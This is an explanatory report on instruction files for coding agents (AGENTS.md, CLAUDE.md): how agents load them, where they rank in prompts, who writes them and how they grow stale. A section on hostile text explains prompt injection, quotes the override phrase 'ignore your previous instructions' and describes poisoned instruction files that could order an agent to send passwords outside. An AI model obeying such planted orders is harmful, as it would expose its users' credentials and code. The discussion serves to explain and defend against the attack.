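# Standing instruction files for coding agents: who owns them, where they come from and how they go out of date

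## What standing instruction files are and how agents load them

A standing instruction file is a text file in which developers write, in ordinary language, what a coding agent should know and do when it works on their project. The agent loads the file automatically at the start of every session. A typical file contains the command that runs the tests, a short map of the folders and the team's style conventions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found such files in about a quarter of the popular, active projects on GitHub, a site where developers host and share code.

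A repository is a project's folder of files and the history of changes to them. A commit is one entry in that history, with an author, a date and a short message. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into the shared version of the project, so colleagues can read the change first. A coding agent is a program through which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code until it has finished a task.

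*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's agent. The program assembles a text called the prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request such as "list the files in this folder". The program carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one task. Apart from anything it picked up in training, the model's only information about the project comes from the prompt.

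Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also starts every session with a fresh context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once), so explanations from earlier sessions are lost unless someone wrote them down. Anthropic's documentation recommends adding to the instruction file when the model makes the same mistake twice, when a code review catches something the model should have known, when a developer repeats a correction from the last session, or when a new teammate would need the same context. For removing lines, Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines and reviewing it periodically, and provides commands that propose cuts and corrections when a user runs them.

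### From many file names to AGENTS.md

At first, each coding agent had its own name for the instruction file. Claude Code looked for CLAUDE.md, Google's Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md, GitHub's Copilot for copilot-instructions.md and the Cursor editor for .cursorrules. A team using several agents had to maintain the same advice in several files. Socket's *AGENTS.md Gains Traction as an Open Format for AI Coding Agents* dates the idea of one common file to May 2025, when developers were complaining about this fragmentation, and reports that the first tools were adding support by July. OpenAI gives August 2025 as the release date for AGENTS.md and says it began as an internal solution. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) followed at the end of that month. In December 2025, OpenAI handed the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation.

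The tools agreed on little more than the name and location of a plain Markdown file (text with light marks for headings and lists), which sits at the top of the repository. Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, stresses that no vendor or committee forced the choice, and adds that a format can spread because it is convenient, so its spread is not evidence that it helps.

Claude Code added support for AGENTS.md later than the other major agents, on September 18, 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog. Five days later, support was extended to sessions that run through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock. Griffiths had already counted Claude Code among the adopters in July 2026, but may have been thinking of workarounds. Developers had long been writing a CLAUDE.md whose only line imported AGENTS.md, or making one name a link to the other. Zarzycki found that in repositories with both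 files, CLAUDE.md usually just points to AGENTS.md, and that most projects that have adopted instruction files since May 2026 started with AGENTS.md.

The older file names are still in use, and several agents now load files with more than one of these names. The table combines vendors' statements with the overview in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026).

| Agent | Project files it loads |
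|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | CLAUDE.md, CLAUDE.local.md, files in .claude/rules/; by default AGENTS.md only where the project has no CLAUDE.md |
| Codex (OpenAI) | AGENTS.md, AGENTS.override.md |
| Copilot coding agent (GitHub) | copilot-instructions.md and *.instructions.md files under .github/, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md |
| Cursor | AGENTS.md; formerly .cursorrules, which Treude and Baltes call deprecated |
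| Gemini CLI (Google) | GEMINI.md; also on OpenAI's list of AGENTS.md adopters |

### What happens when a session starts

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in the folder shop/payments. By Anthropic's current documentation, the program then does the following:

1. It loads a managed CLAUDE.md, if the developer's organisation has installed one on the machine.
2. It loads the developer's personal file from the home folder, ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md, which applies to every project.
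3. It collects each CLAUDE.md from the top of the file system down to payments. After the CLAUDE.md in each folder it adds any CLAUDE.local.md, a file for private notes that the developer keeps out of the shared repository.
4. Where a file contains an import, a path with an @ sign in front, it pulls in the text of the other file, through at most four hops. It strips out HTML comments, so maintainers can leave notes for each other that the model does not see.
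5. It joins everything into one text, the broadest file first and the one nearest to payments last.

Claude Code loads instruction files in folders below the payments folder only when the model opens a file in the same folder as them. Similarly, it loads rules that a team has tied to certain file types only when the model opens a file of that type.

The program loads AGENTS.md only if the search in step 3 finds nothing. According to Anthropic's documentation, CLAUDE.local.md counts as a find. So if a developer adds private notes in CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, the program stops loading the team's file on that machine until the developer changes a setting.

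Codex loads instruction files in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it reads a personal file in ~/.codex, then at most one file per folder from the root of the repository down to the current folder. A file named AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md beside it. Codex stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB, so a long file at the root can prevent more specific ones further down from loading. Claude Code has no comparable cap on what it loads at launch and skips a file only above 4 MiB, though Anthropic warns that long files make the model less likely to follow instructions.

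Neither program resolves contradictions between the files it joins. OpenAI says that files closer to the current folder override earlier ones, but the mechanism it gives is that they appear later in the prompt. Anthropic says that the model may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions.

### Where the text lands, and what it outranks

Each part of a prompt has a role. Bolin lists four for OpenAI's models, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Codex starts the prompt with its built-in instructions and tool definitions, then adds a developer message about file and network permissions and any developer text from the user's settings. Next, it adds a user message with the standing instructions, another naming the current folder, and finally the task. *Update user instruction message format (#6010)*, a change to the Codex source code, set the format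 for AGENTS.md as a user message with a heading that names the file and its folder, followed by the file's contents inside a tag called INSTRUCTIONS.

Claude Code also sends the file as a user message directly after the system prompt, but with more insistent wording around it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces an introduction stating that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". Anthropic tells users, more mildly, that Claude treats the file as context and that strict compliance isn't guaranteed. Both can be true because the model receives a strongly worded request, but no part of the program checks whether it complied. For anything that must happen or must never happen, Anthropic refers users to permission settings and to hooks, commands that the program runs at fixed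 moments regardless of what the model decides.

The role matters because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text where a model will read it so that the model follows that person instead of its user. Agents are exposed to this because they read a lot of text their users never wrote, such as web pages, error messages and other people's code. A crude injection is a line on a web page that reads "ignore your previous instructions", followed by an order. If a model gave every sentence equal weight, anyone who could put text in front of it could give it orders.

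AI developers respond by training their models on an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority in which system and user messages outrank text that tools return. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. The ranking takes effect when two texts conflict. When no instruction covers a matter, agents do act on tool output, for instance by trying the fix an error message suggests.

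The same person may have written a line in AGENTS.md and a line in inventory.py, but the two reach the model differently. The AGENTS.md line arrives in a user message, while the inventory.py line arrives as tool output, and only when the model opens the file. If they disagree about how the project prints its messages, the hierarchy gives AGENTS.md priority, even if its line is two years out of date. It ranks text by how it arrived, regardless of accuracy.

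Xu and Wu use this to explain why, in their experiment, agents mostly followed an outdated file over the code in front of them. Their explanation fits how the programs deliver the file and the code, but the behaviour could have a simpler one. A sensible newcomer who found code that ignored a written convention might also conclude that the code was out of date.

Vendors can make further distinctions within the user role only through text, which the model weighs along with the rest of its input. An earlier version of Codex's prompt, in a change titled *prompt to read AGENTS.md files (#3122)*, ranked direct instructions in the conversation above AGENTS.md files, and deeper AGENTS.md files above shallower ones.

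### The same wording for a rule and for a description

A short example file shows why outdated lines are hard to spot:

```
# AGENTS.md

- Run the tests before committing.
- Use print() for progress messages.
- API handlers live in src/api/handlers/.
```

A rule tells the agent to do or avoid something. The line about tests is a rule. Because it doesn't describe the code, a code change can't make it false, though the team may change its mind about it. The line about API handlers is a description, and anyone can check it by looking in the folder.

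The print() line is phrased as a rule, but it may only describe the code as it was when somebody wrote the line ("we use print for messages"). Xu and Wu see this as the root of the problem. When the team moves from print to logging, a more structured way of recording what a program does, the description becomes false, but the line still reads as an instruction. The line could also be a decision about the future. A team moving from logging to print would write the same words while its code still used logging, and would want the agent to obey them. The wording is the same in both cases, but the dates might help distinguish them. A print() line older than the first use of logging is probably a leftover, and a newer one is probably a plan.

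Many lines combine a rule with a description of the project. "Run npm test before committing" tells the agent what to do, but it also states that a command called npm test exists. Anthropic's advice on writing good instructions uses the word "instructions" for both "Use 2-space indentation" and a statement of where the API handlers live. Annotators also have trouble separating rules from descriptions. In Zarzycki's review, a human and the models agreed on which of the two a statement was in 82 to 83% of cases.

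### Ownership, provenance and decay

The owner of an instruction file is the person or team responsible for its content. Some projects name an owner, while in others the only sign of who owns the file is who keeps editing it. Without an owner, lines that are no longer useful tend to stay, because whoever deletes a line has to be confident that nobody needs it.

Provenance is the record of who or what wrote a piece of text, when, and how it entered the repository. Text can now enter in more ways than before. A developer can type a line by hand or ask the agent to add it. Claude Code's /init command inspects the code and drafts a whole file, and its /import command appends a copy of another agent's instructions. Once in the file, all these lines look alike. The commit history shows who committed the text and when, but another person or a tool may have written it.

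Instruction file formats do little to help teams track owners or review dates. In the header of a rules file, Claude Code reads only the field that specifies which paths the rules apply to, and ignores any other field without an error. A team can add an owner or a review date there, but neither affects how the file loads.

A stale instruction is a line that was correct when its author wrote it, that a later change made false, and that is still in the file. Treude and Baltes use the term "context rot" for the growing gap between what an instruction file states and what is true of the project. (Other researchers use the phrase for a model's falling accuracy on long inputs, a separate problem.) Engineers who run servers have an older name for the general pattern, configuration drift, meaning that a system's actual state has moved away from its declared one. Treude and Baltes attribute context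 rot to a lack of automatic checking. Compilers and automated tests check code all the time, so a mistake there soon breaks something, but a mistake in prose breaks nothing and remains until a person notices it. Xu and Wu found an example in a vendor's own repository, where the AGENTS.md file for Codex CLI contained, for 24 days, an instruction to update a document that the maintainers had already deleted.

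### Honest text that became false, and hostile text

A stale file's instructions were once legitimate, whereas a poisoned file contains instructions written by an attacker. The attacker might slip them into a pull request, or publish a useful-looking repository and wait for people to open it with an agent.

The instruction hierarchy gives little protection against malicious instructions in AGENTS.md. Models are trained to discount instructions in tool output, such as the text of a web page, but AGENTS.md arrives as a user message, in the same role as the developer's own request. That role can therefore carry text from the developer, from colleagues who edited the file over the years, and from a stranger who wrote a repository the developer just downloaded.

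When a project's instruction file imports text from outside the working folder, Claude Code first shows the user a list of the imported files and asks for approval. Anthropic says this is a precaution against files that other people commit to a shared project. The dialog covers only imports, so it doesn't stop an attacker who writes directly into CLAUDE.md.

Stale instructions and malicious ones call for different checks. Comparing the file with the code can expose a stale line about a deleted function, but it will miss an order to send passwords to an outside address, since that order need not contradict the code. Checking who wrote each line may catch the attacker's order, but it will miss a stale line that a trusted colleague wrote in good faith.

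Automatic loading makes mistaken or malicious instructions recur. A wrong instruction typed into a conversation normally lasts only as long as that conversation, and a poisoned web page affects only the sessions that open it. A bad line in an instruction file at the root of a repository enters every session in which the agent loads the file, for every member of the team, even when the line is irrelevant to the task. Codex rebuilds its chain of instruction files on each run. Claude Code also reloads the project's main file after it condenses a long conversation to free up space, so the bad line returns when most of the conversation has been reduced to a summary. A bad line in a subfolder's file does less damage, because Claude Code loads that file only when the model works in that subfolder.

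After someone corrects the file, developers' other copies of the repository and any unfinished branches keep the old text until someone updates them. Agents started there continue to load the old instructions.

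## Surveys of repositories: what the files say and who or what wrote them

The file formats have no working field for an author or owner, so researchers must infer who wrote the files from their text and commit history. Zarzycki's census is the most detailed attempt. On October 16, 2026, Zarzycki listed the recently active public GitHub repositories that had at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users) and were written mainly in one of thirteen programming languages, leaving out copies and archived projects. Of these 22,854 repositories, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md at the root. The share rose from 23.2% of projects with fewer than 5,000 stars to 59.6% of the 89 most-starred. It also varied by language, from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript.

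The census covers root files only, so a project that keeps its instructions in subfolders counts as having none. Another 646 projects had only some other format, such as Copilot's. The share comes to 29.1% when all the formats on Zarzycki's list are counted.

### Why adoption estimates run from 5% to 66%

Earlier surveys found much lower figures. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) searched 10,000 mature, popular projects in late 2025 and found instruction files in 466, or 5%. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) checked 32,564 projects in February 2026 and found files in 2,586, or 7.9%.

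Timing probably explains most of the gap. Zarzycki dated each project's adoption by its oldest surviving file, and only 1,295 of the 6,006 adopters had one by the end of 2025. That is 5.7% of the census population, close to what Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because this method can't date files deleted before October 2026. Still, more than three quarters of the adopters began using the files in 2026, so an adoption rate is hard to interpret without a date.

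The share of repositories with instruction files also depends on which projects a survey includes. Several surveys start from AIDev, a dataset of 116,211 repositories in which coding agents had opened pull requests by July 2025. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, found instruction files in 1,925 (23%) of the 8,370 AIDev repositories with at least five stars. Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, estimated that 21.7% of all AIDev repositories used at least one of seven practices, compared with 65.3% of those with more than 100 stars. The practices include instruction files, written specifications and records of design decisions, so the rates for instruction files alone can't be higher. They also warn that projects using agents by mid-2025 were early adopters, which probably pushes the estimates up.

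*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) samples 1,000 AIDev repositories and reports 66.2% for the more popular half and 50.2% for the less popular half. The sample can't be typical of the dataset, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily conflict with 21.7%. The third of its four popularity groups has a median of 6,730 stars, while only 2,807 repositories in all of AIDev have more than 100 stars.

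| Survey | Repositories | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | 10,000 mature, popular projects, late 2025 | four file names | 5% |
| Galster and colleagues | 32,564 established projects, February 2026 | instruction files of five tools | 7.9% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 8,370 from AIDev with at least 5 stars | three file names | 23% |
| Díaz and colleagues | all of AIDev, estimated from a sample, August 2026 | any of seven practices | 21.7% |
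| Díaz and colleagues | AIDev repositories with more than 100 stars | any of seven practices | 65.3% |
| Shanto and colleagues | 1,000 from AIDev, in two halves by popularity | four file names | 50.2% and 66.2% |
| Zarzycki | 22,854 with at least 1,000 stars, October 2026 | two file names, root only | 26.3% |

Star thresholds also exclude many small projects. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, searched GitHub for the file name .cursorrules and collected 12,110 files. Their search found only repositories that have the file, so it can't give an adoption rate, but it shows where such files turn up. The median repository had 29 commits, and 68.5% had a single maintainer. Sun and colleagues suspect many are toy projects.

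A configuration file does not prove that anyone uses an agent. Galster and colleagues found commits by agents in 72.1% of the projects that had some agent configuration. This is a lower bound, because many agents leave no mark on their commits.

### Most rules come without a reason

Zarzycki used a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to split the files into 341,852 statements, each making one claim or giving one instruction. A stronger model, Sonnet 5.5, labelled the statements of 992 sampled projects, and most of the headline percentages come from those labels. The median project has 818 words of instructions. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions, and the rest are references, such as commands and links.

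The files give no reason for 74.0% of the statements that order or permit something. Most projects (82.9%) explain at least one of their rules, but only 10.8% cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in their files.

Outdated rules are hard to remove from a file when it doesn't give the reasons for them. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues quote a rule against hard-coded waits that states its purpose, which is to prevent timing issues on the machines that run the automated tests. A maintainer who has since fixed those issues knows that the rule can go. Authors usually leave out the purpose, so the maintainer has to guess whether a rule is still needed.

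Many teams write rules about the instruction files themselves. Zarzycki found at least one such rule in 52.7% of projects, or in 44.3% when the model sorted rules by topic instead of by what they govern. Shanto and colleagues, who classified whole sections, found guidance on maintenance or on when to update in 26.6% of files, averaged over four formats. None of these figures measures whether anyone follows the guidance.

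Much of the remaining content can become false when the code changes. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled 332 files by hand and found testing procedures in 75.9%, implementation details such as code style in 70.8%, the system's architecture in 68.1% and security in only 14.8%. Their 16 categories cover everything in the files, and none concerns who is responsible for the file.

Zarzycki's model-made labels need more caution than the hand-made ones. To check them, Zarzycki planned to label 100 statements but labelled only 60, before seeing the models' answers. The models chose the same broad subject area as Zarzycki in only 43 to 50% of cases, and the same specific subject in 32 to 37%. Sonnet and the larger Opus model agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, all the models came from Anthropic and may interpret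 statements in similar ways, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right.

The 44.3% for rules about instruction files depends on these subject labels and could be far off. The check didn't cover whether a rule gives a reason, so the 74.0% relies only on the model's judgement, though spotting a reason is presumably easier than picking one of 57 subjects. Only one person did the check, so it can't show how often two people would have agreed. In the study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, two people labelled every file and agreed on 80.3% of the labels.

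### Traces of generators, tools and other projects

Zarzycki also looked for signs of where the text came from and found at least one in 33.1% of projects. These signs were either traces in the text itself or an agent's signature on the commit that first added the instruction file.

The most common trace in the text comes from the /init command. Claude Code's version starts its draft with a fixed line, and Codex's uses a recognisable set of headings. Zarzycki found such signatures in 948 projects (15.8%), 692 of which had Claude Code's line word for word. An exact match is good evidence that /init drafted the first version, or that someone copied a file that /init had drafted. It gives little evidence of who or what wrote the other lines, since 82.4% of these projects edited their files afterwards.

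A person might choose the same headings as Codex, so a signature doesn't prove that a tool wrote the file. A missing signature is even weaker evidence of who wrote it, because developers can delete the opening line and other tools leave no signature. Signatures are rarer in the most popular projects (9.4%, against 17.1% in the least popular tier), perhaps because their developers write more of the text themselves or edit the tool's draft more thoroughly.

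Some tools add text to an existing instruction file. In 44 projects, the development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites, had inserted a block warning the model that the framework may differ from what was in its training data. Turborepo, Nx, Laravel Boost and the beads issue tracker insert similar blocks, and 93 projects (1.6%) had at least one such block. The tools put markers around their blocks, so a reader can tell that the text came from the tool's developers rather than the team. However, the commit history names the team member who committed the file, and people can still edit the text between the markers.

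Zarzycki also found 205 projects (3.4%) that shared a paragraph of at least 80 characters, word for word, with the files of at least two other owners. About half of them also had generator text or a tool's block. Of the other 104, 32 had the same set of guidelines on how a coding agent should behave. Matching text suggests a common source, but it doesn't show who copied from whom, or whether everyone copied from the same blog post.

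*Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) reports far more copying in Cursor's rules files. Across 401 repositories, 28.7% of the lines were exact duplicates. This measure was looser because it counted single lines, including generic advice that many people might word the same way. But Jiang and Nam also traced some of the copies to template collections, projects with a similar set-up and the documentation of software that the project used.

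One project's file included an instruction, copied from a software kit's own repository, to use version 3 of the kit. If the kit's developers move to version 4, they can update their own file, but the copy will stay out of date until someone at the other project notices. A chatbot almost certainly drafted a few of the files, which still contained its reply beginning "Okay, I can help you".

### Commits with an agent's signature

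Some agents sign their commits, either with a line at the end of the message naming the agent as co-author or with their own e-mail address. Zarzycki found that 17.7% of projects created their instruction file in an AI-marked commit, and 36.4% have a later AI-marked edit to the file. Of all 106,279 commits to instruction files in the census, 24.5% are AI-marked.

A mark shows that an agent took part in the commit, but not which words it chose. A developer may have dictated a rule and asked the agent to save it, or the agent may have come up with the rule by itself. One commit can contain both kinds of text.

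The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. In data up to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching for the agent's own account as author would have found only 3.3% of these. They could recognise almost all the others only by text in the commit message, which a developer can switch off or delete. In their December 2024 data, they found no marked commits for Cursor, although 28,909 projects contained its configuration file.

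AI-mark rates therefore depend as much on whether particular tools mark their commits as on the use of AI. In Zarzycki's census, 88.0% of the adopting projects with recent AI-marked commits had marks from Claude.

Pull requests give a somewhat fuller picture, because contributors describe their work there. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files, and searched the descriptions and comments for admissions of AI use. Agents or bots opened 12.8% of the pull requests, another 14.0% carried a machine-generated mark, and in 6.7% a person mentioned having used AI. Yang and colleagues label the other 66.4% "pure human", meaning only that they found no sign of AI, and they treat their AI total of about a third as a lower bound.

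### Projects disagree on whether to record AI use

Some projects use their instruction files to require or prohibit acknowledgement of AI use. Among the 1,739 files with rules on commit messages in Zarzycki's census, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. Among the 1,345 files with rules on pull request descriptions, however, 5.7% require contributors to disclose AI use and 1.9% prohibit disclosure. These counts use labels from the weakest of the three models, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

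The two tendencies mostly come from different projects, but a single project could have both without contradiction. A team might want reviewers to know that an agent wrote the code, but want the permanent history to name only the person responsible for it. In line with this, 5.9% of the files with commit-message rules require a sign-off, a signature or a human author.

A ban on AI credits also affects the history of the instruction file itself. If the agent obeys, its later edits to AGENTS.md are recorded under the developer's name alone. A researcher who counts AI credits will therefore find less AI use in a project with a ban than in one that uses AI just as much but has no ban. Zarzycki found 141 projects whose files prohibit AI attribution, about 2% of adopters, so the bans can't have distorted the overall rates much. Within those projects, though, a researcher can't use a missing credit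 to judge whether a person or an agent wrote a particular line.

### Who stands behind a given line

Suppose a developer finds the line "Never edit the generated client by hand" in AGENTS.md and wonders whether it still applies. Git, which keeps the commit history, has a blame command that shows the last commit to change each line, with a name and a date. In most projects this is the best lead available.

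Git blame can miss the original source of a line. In 396 projects, the team started with a CLAUDE.md and later turned it into a pointer to AGENTS.md. Two thirds did this in the same commit that created AGENTS.md, which suggests that they moved the old text across. For moved text, blame shows when the move happened and who made it, even if a colleague wrote the line a year earlier. Git can look for the earlier source, but only if the developer requests it.

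The commit may also have been about something else. Yang and colleagues found that 69.0% of the pull requests that changed instruction files also changed other files, typically four, and most often code. The title and discussion of such a pull request may be about a new feature and leave out the rule. If the rule was written without a reason, as about three in four are, the developer has to ask someone.

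Few instruction files list a contact for questions. In the sample of Shanto and colleagues, 25.6% of AGENTS.md files and 17.9% of CLAUDE.md files had a section on ownership or contacts. Even these percentages overstate how many files list someone who can answer questions about the file itself, because a contact for the whole project may know nothing about it.

The commit history of a typical file shows whom to ask about a line, but usually not whether that person wrote it, accepted it from an agent or pasted it from another project. This hardly matters in a project with one maintainer, who is always the person to ask. In a larger team, the person named may never have read the line closely and may be unable to say whether it still applies.

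## Commit histories: how the files grow and who maintains them

Git keeps every past version of an instruction file, so a researcher can follow a single rule from the commit that added it to the commit that removed it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, did this for 1,867 public repositories from the list Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues compiled. A program split every version of every file into rules, counting each instruction clause as one rule and skipping headings, tables and code. It then matched the rules in each version with those in the next, allowing for small changes of wording, and counted any rule without a match as removed. The program recorded 247,694 rule lifetimes. In a hand check of 50 pairs of versions, all its matches were correct, and it had found 93% of the true ones.

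### Growth and wholesale rewrites

On average, the number of rules in a file more than tripled, peaking at 226% above the first version. Files gained a net 4.7 rules per commit, excluding wholesale rewrites. Individual rules hardly got longer.

A minority of fast-growing files pulls this average up. Among files with more than one version, the median file ended with about 1.2 times as many rules as it started with, and 26.6% of repositories ended with fewer. At the end of the record, the median file had 39 rules, and one in ten had 131 or more. Chakrabarti writes that the files "grow without bound", which describes the fast-growing files much better than the typical file.

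Most rules that are removed are removed in bulk. Chakrabarti defines a rewrite as a commit that removes at least 75% of the rules in a file that holds at least five. Only 1,077 commits were rewrites, but they account for 67.2% of all removals (84,233 rules). The median rewrite removed 52 rules and added 12. Lowering the threshold to 25% raises the share of removals that happen in bulk to about 85%, so few rules are singled out for removal.

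In 30.6% of rewrites, the file was left with no rules. Some of these teams may have moved the text elsewhere, but Chakrabarti found text moved to a neighbouring instruction file in only 3.3% of rewrites. That check would probably miss text moved into ordinary documentation.

The files grow again after a rewrite. Fifty-two files had at least ten commits on each side of their first rewrite. The rewrite cut the median file by 73.1%, and ten commits later it was still 60.7% below its old size. Chakrabarti puts growth at 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and 4.8% after it, but the second figure is a percentage of a much smaller file. Measured against their size just before the rewrite, the files gained about 21 percentage points in the ten commits before it and regained 12 in the ten after. In shorter windows of two to five commits, which include more files, the files regained more after the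 rewrite than they had gained before it. Regrowth therefore seems to be fastest right after the cut.

Some of that regrowth is old rules coming back. In 60% of the cases where a new rule restated one the file used to contain, a rewrite had removed the earlier version. Some teams evidently cut rules they still needed.

The commit titles give little information about why teams rewrite their files. Of 1,018 titles, 5.0% mention that the file had become too long or needed trimming, and none mentions that it had stopped working. These titles don't support Chakrabarti's stronger claim that files grow until agents become "non-functional".

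### The deletion hazard

To explain why people so rarely remove single rules, Chakrabarti uses survival analysis. The deletion hazard, h(a), is the probability that someone deletes a rule at the next commit, given that the rule is still in the file at age a. Age is measured in commits to the file since the rule appeared, not in days. Rewrites don't count as deletions, because a maintainer who clears out a whole file isn't judging each rule. Chakrabarti stops tracking the affected rules at that point, which leaves 40,355 deletions to analyse.

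The model behind the analysis assumes that a careful maintainer deletes a rule only if two things hold: the maintainer can still find out why the rule is there, and the rule turns out to be unnecessary. This gives

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

where ρ(a) is the probability that the reason is still recoverable at age a, and s(a) is the probability that a rule of that age is unnecessary.

Without knowing the reason for a rule, a maintainer would have to find out by experiment whether it matters. Removing one rule at a time is not enough, because if two rules both make the agent run the tests, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both causes trouble. A complete check would have to try every combination of rules, and a file with 39 rules has about 550 billion. A maintainer can instead delete a rule and see whether anyone complains, but this could cause a fault that nobody connects with the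 deleted line, so leaving the rule in place is safer for the maintainer.

Chakrabarti assumes that recoverability falls geometrically, meaning by the same proportion with every commit:

ρ(a) = e^(−ba)

The rate of forgetting is b, and ρ halves after ln 2 / b commits (the half-life).

Whether rules stay forever depends on how fast the hazard falls. The probability that a rule survives to age a is the product of its chances of surviving each commit:

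S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

If the hazard stays at 3%, this product shrinks towards zero, so every rule is eventually deleted, half of them within about 23 commits. If a team adds five rules per commit, its file would level off at about 167 rules, when deletions balance additions.

A falling hazard makes some rules permanent only if it falls fast enough. If it fell in proportion to 1/a, where a is the rule's age, the hazards would add up to infinity and every rule would eventually be deleted. Under geometric decay, each hazard is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the hazards add up to a finite number and some share of rules is never deleted. Chakrabarti calls this share S∞. If a team adds A rules per commit, the expected size of the file after t commits is approximately A × S∞ × t, which keeps growing as long as the team keeps adding rules.

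### A worked example with the fitted values

Chakrabarti fitted the geometric curve separately to each repository with enough deletions and combined the results. The estimates are b = 0.222, which is a half-life of 3.1 commits, and s = 0.072, held constant at all ages. The hazard at a rule's first commit is therefore 0.072 × e^(−0.222), or 5.8%, and each later hazard is about 80% of the one before. For 100 rules added at the same time, the model gives the following:

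| Commits since the rules were added | Hazard at that commit | Rules still in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94.2 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 89.9 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 86.6 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 82.0 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 76.9 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 74.8 |
| No limit | approaches 0 | 74.5 |

Most deletions happen within a rule's first few commits. A rule that survives ten commits is almost permanent, since only about 2.4 of the remaining 76.9 rules will ever be deleted. If each commit adds five rules, the file has roughly 375 rules after 100 commits, compared with about 160 if every rule had a constant 3% chance of deletion at each commit.

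The 74.5% applies to a file that nobody ever rewrites, so it isn't a forecast for real files, where rewrites account for most removals. It also depends on the hazard at ages for which there is little data. If the hazard settled at 0.5% per commit instead of approaching zero, half of the long-lived rules would be gone after about another 140 commits.

One of Chakrabarti's own estimates suggests a slower decline. Over the first 50 commits, with all the files taken together, the hazard falls by about 4% per commit, or by half every 16 commits. The two estimates come from different methods, and a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out could produce both. But if the hazard started from the same s = 0.072 and kept falling at this slower rate, only about 19% of the rules would stay for good. The evidence that the hazard falls is therefore much stronger than the evidence that three quarters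 of the rules are permanent.

### Rival explanations for the falling hazard

Chakrabarti tests four other processes that could affect how deletions vary with age: rules going stale, files drifting to new topics, fragile rules being deleted early, and maintainers spreading a fixed amount of effort over longer and longer files.

The hazard of deletion falls as rules age, under every threshold that Chakrabarti tried. If staleness drove deletions, the hazard would rise with age, because the project has had more time to change around older rules. This is good evidence that maintainers aren't reliably removing rules as they go out of date, but it is no evidence that old rules are still correct. The hazard would also fall if people hesitated to delete rules they no longer understood, and stale rules would then accumulate.

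Topic drift also predicts a rising hazard, since rules become irrelevant and get deleted as a file's topics change. Chakrabarti also found that people deleted their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people's. Memory can explain this difference, but drift can't, because a rule is equally irrelevant whoever wrote it. The ratio falls to 1.16 when the comparison is between rules in the same section at the same commit. Other explanations are possible, such as politeness, since many people are more comfortable deleting their own text than a colleague's.

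The effort explanation is partly right. If maintainers spent a fixed amount of effort on deleting, the number of deletions wouldn't depend on the length of the file. If each rule had its own chance of being deleted, regardless of file length, doubling the number of rules would double the deletions. In the data, doubling a file's length increases deletions by about 67%, between the two predictions. Longer files get less attention per rule, but the chance that a rule is deleted still falls with age after Chakrabarti controls for file size.

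Fragility is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. If some rules are bad from the start and maintainers quickly delete them, the survivors are mostly good rules, and the hazard falls with age even if nobody forgets anything. A curve based on this idea fits very poorly in the main analysis. In a second analysis, which also includes repositories with few deletions, it fits almost as well as the geometric curve, explaining 54% of the variation while the geometric curve explains 66%. Under the fragility curve, maintainers eventually delete every rule, but so slowly that the file still grows without limit.

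Chakrabarti also finds that differences in fragility between files account for only 4.8% of the decline, but this test is inconclusive because good and bad rules can sit in the same file. More fundamentally, the histories show only the product ρ(a) × s(a). The fit holds s constant and attributes the whole decline to forgetting, but a falling s would look the same in the histories.

The half-life of 3.1 commits also seems too short to reflect developers forgetting why they wrote an instruction. Sun and colleagues found a median gap of 18.7 hours between commits in the first month of a .cursorrules file. At that pace, 3.1 commits take less than three days, and few developers forget their reasons that quickly. An agent that starts each session with an empty context loses them that fast. The two studies cover different files, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that early deletions may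 have more to do with trial and error, or with agents' lack of memory, than with developers forgetting.

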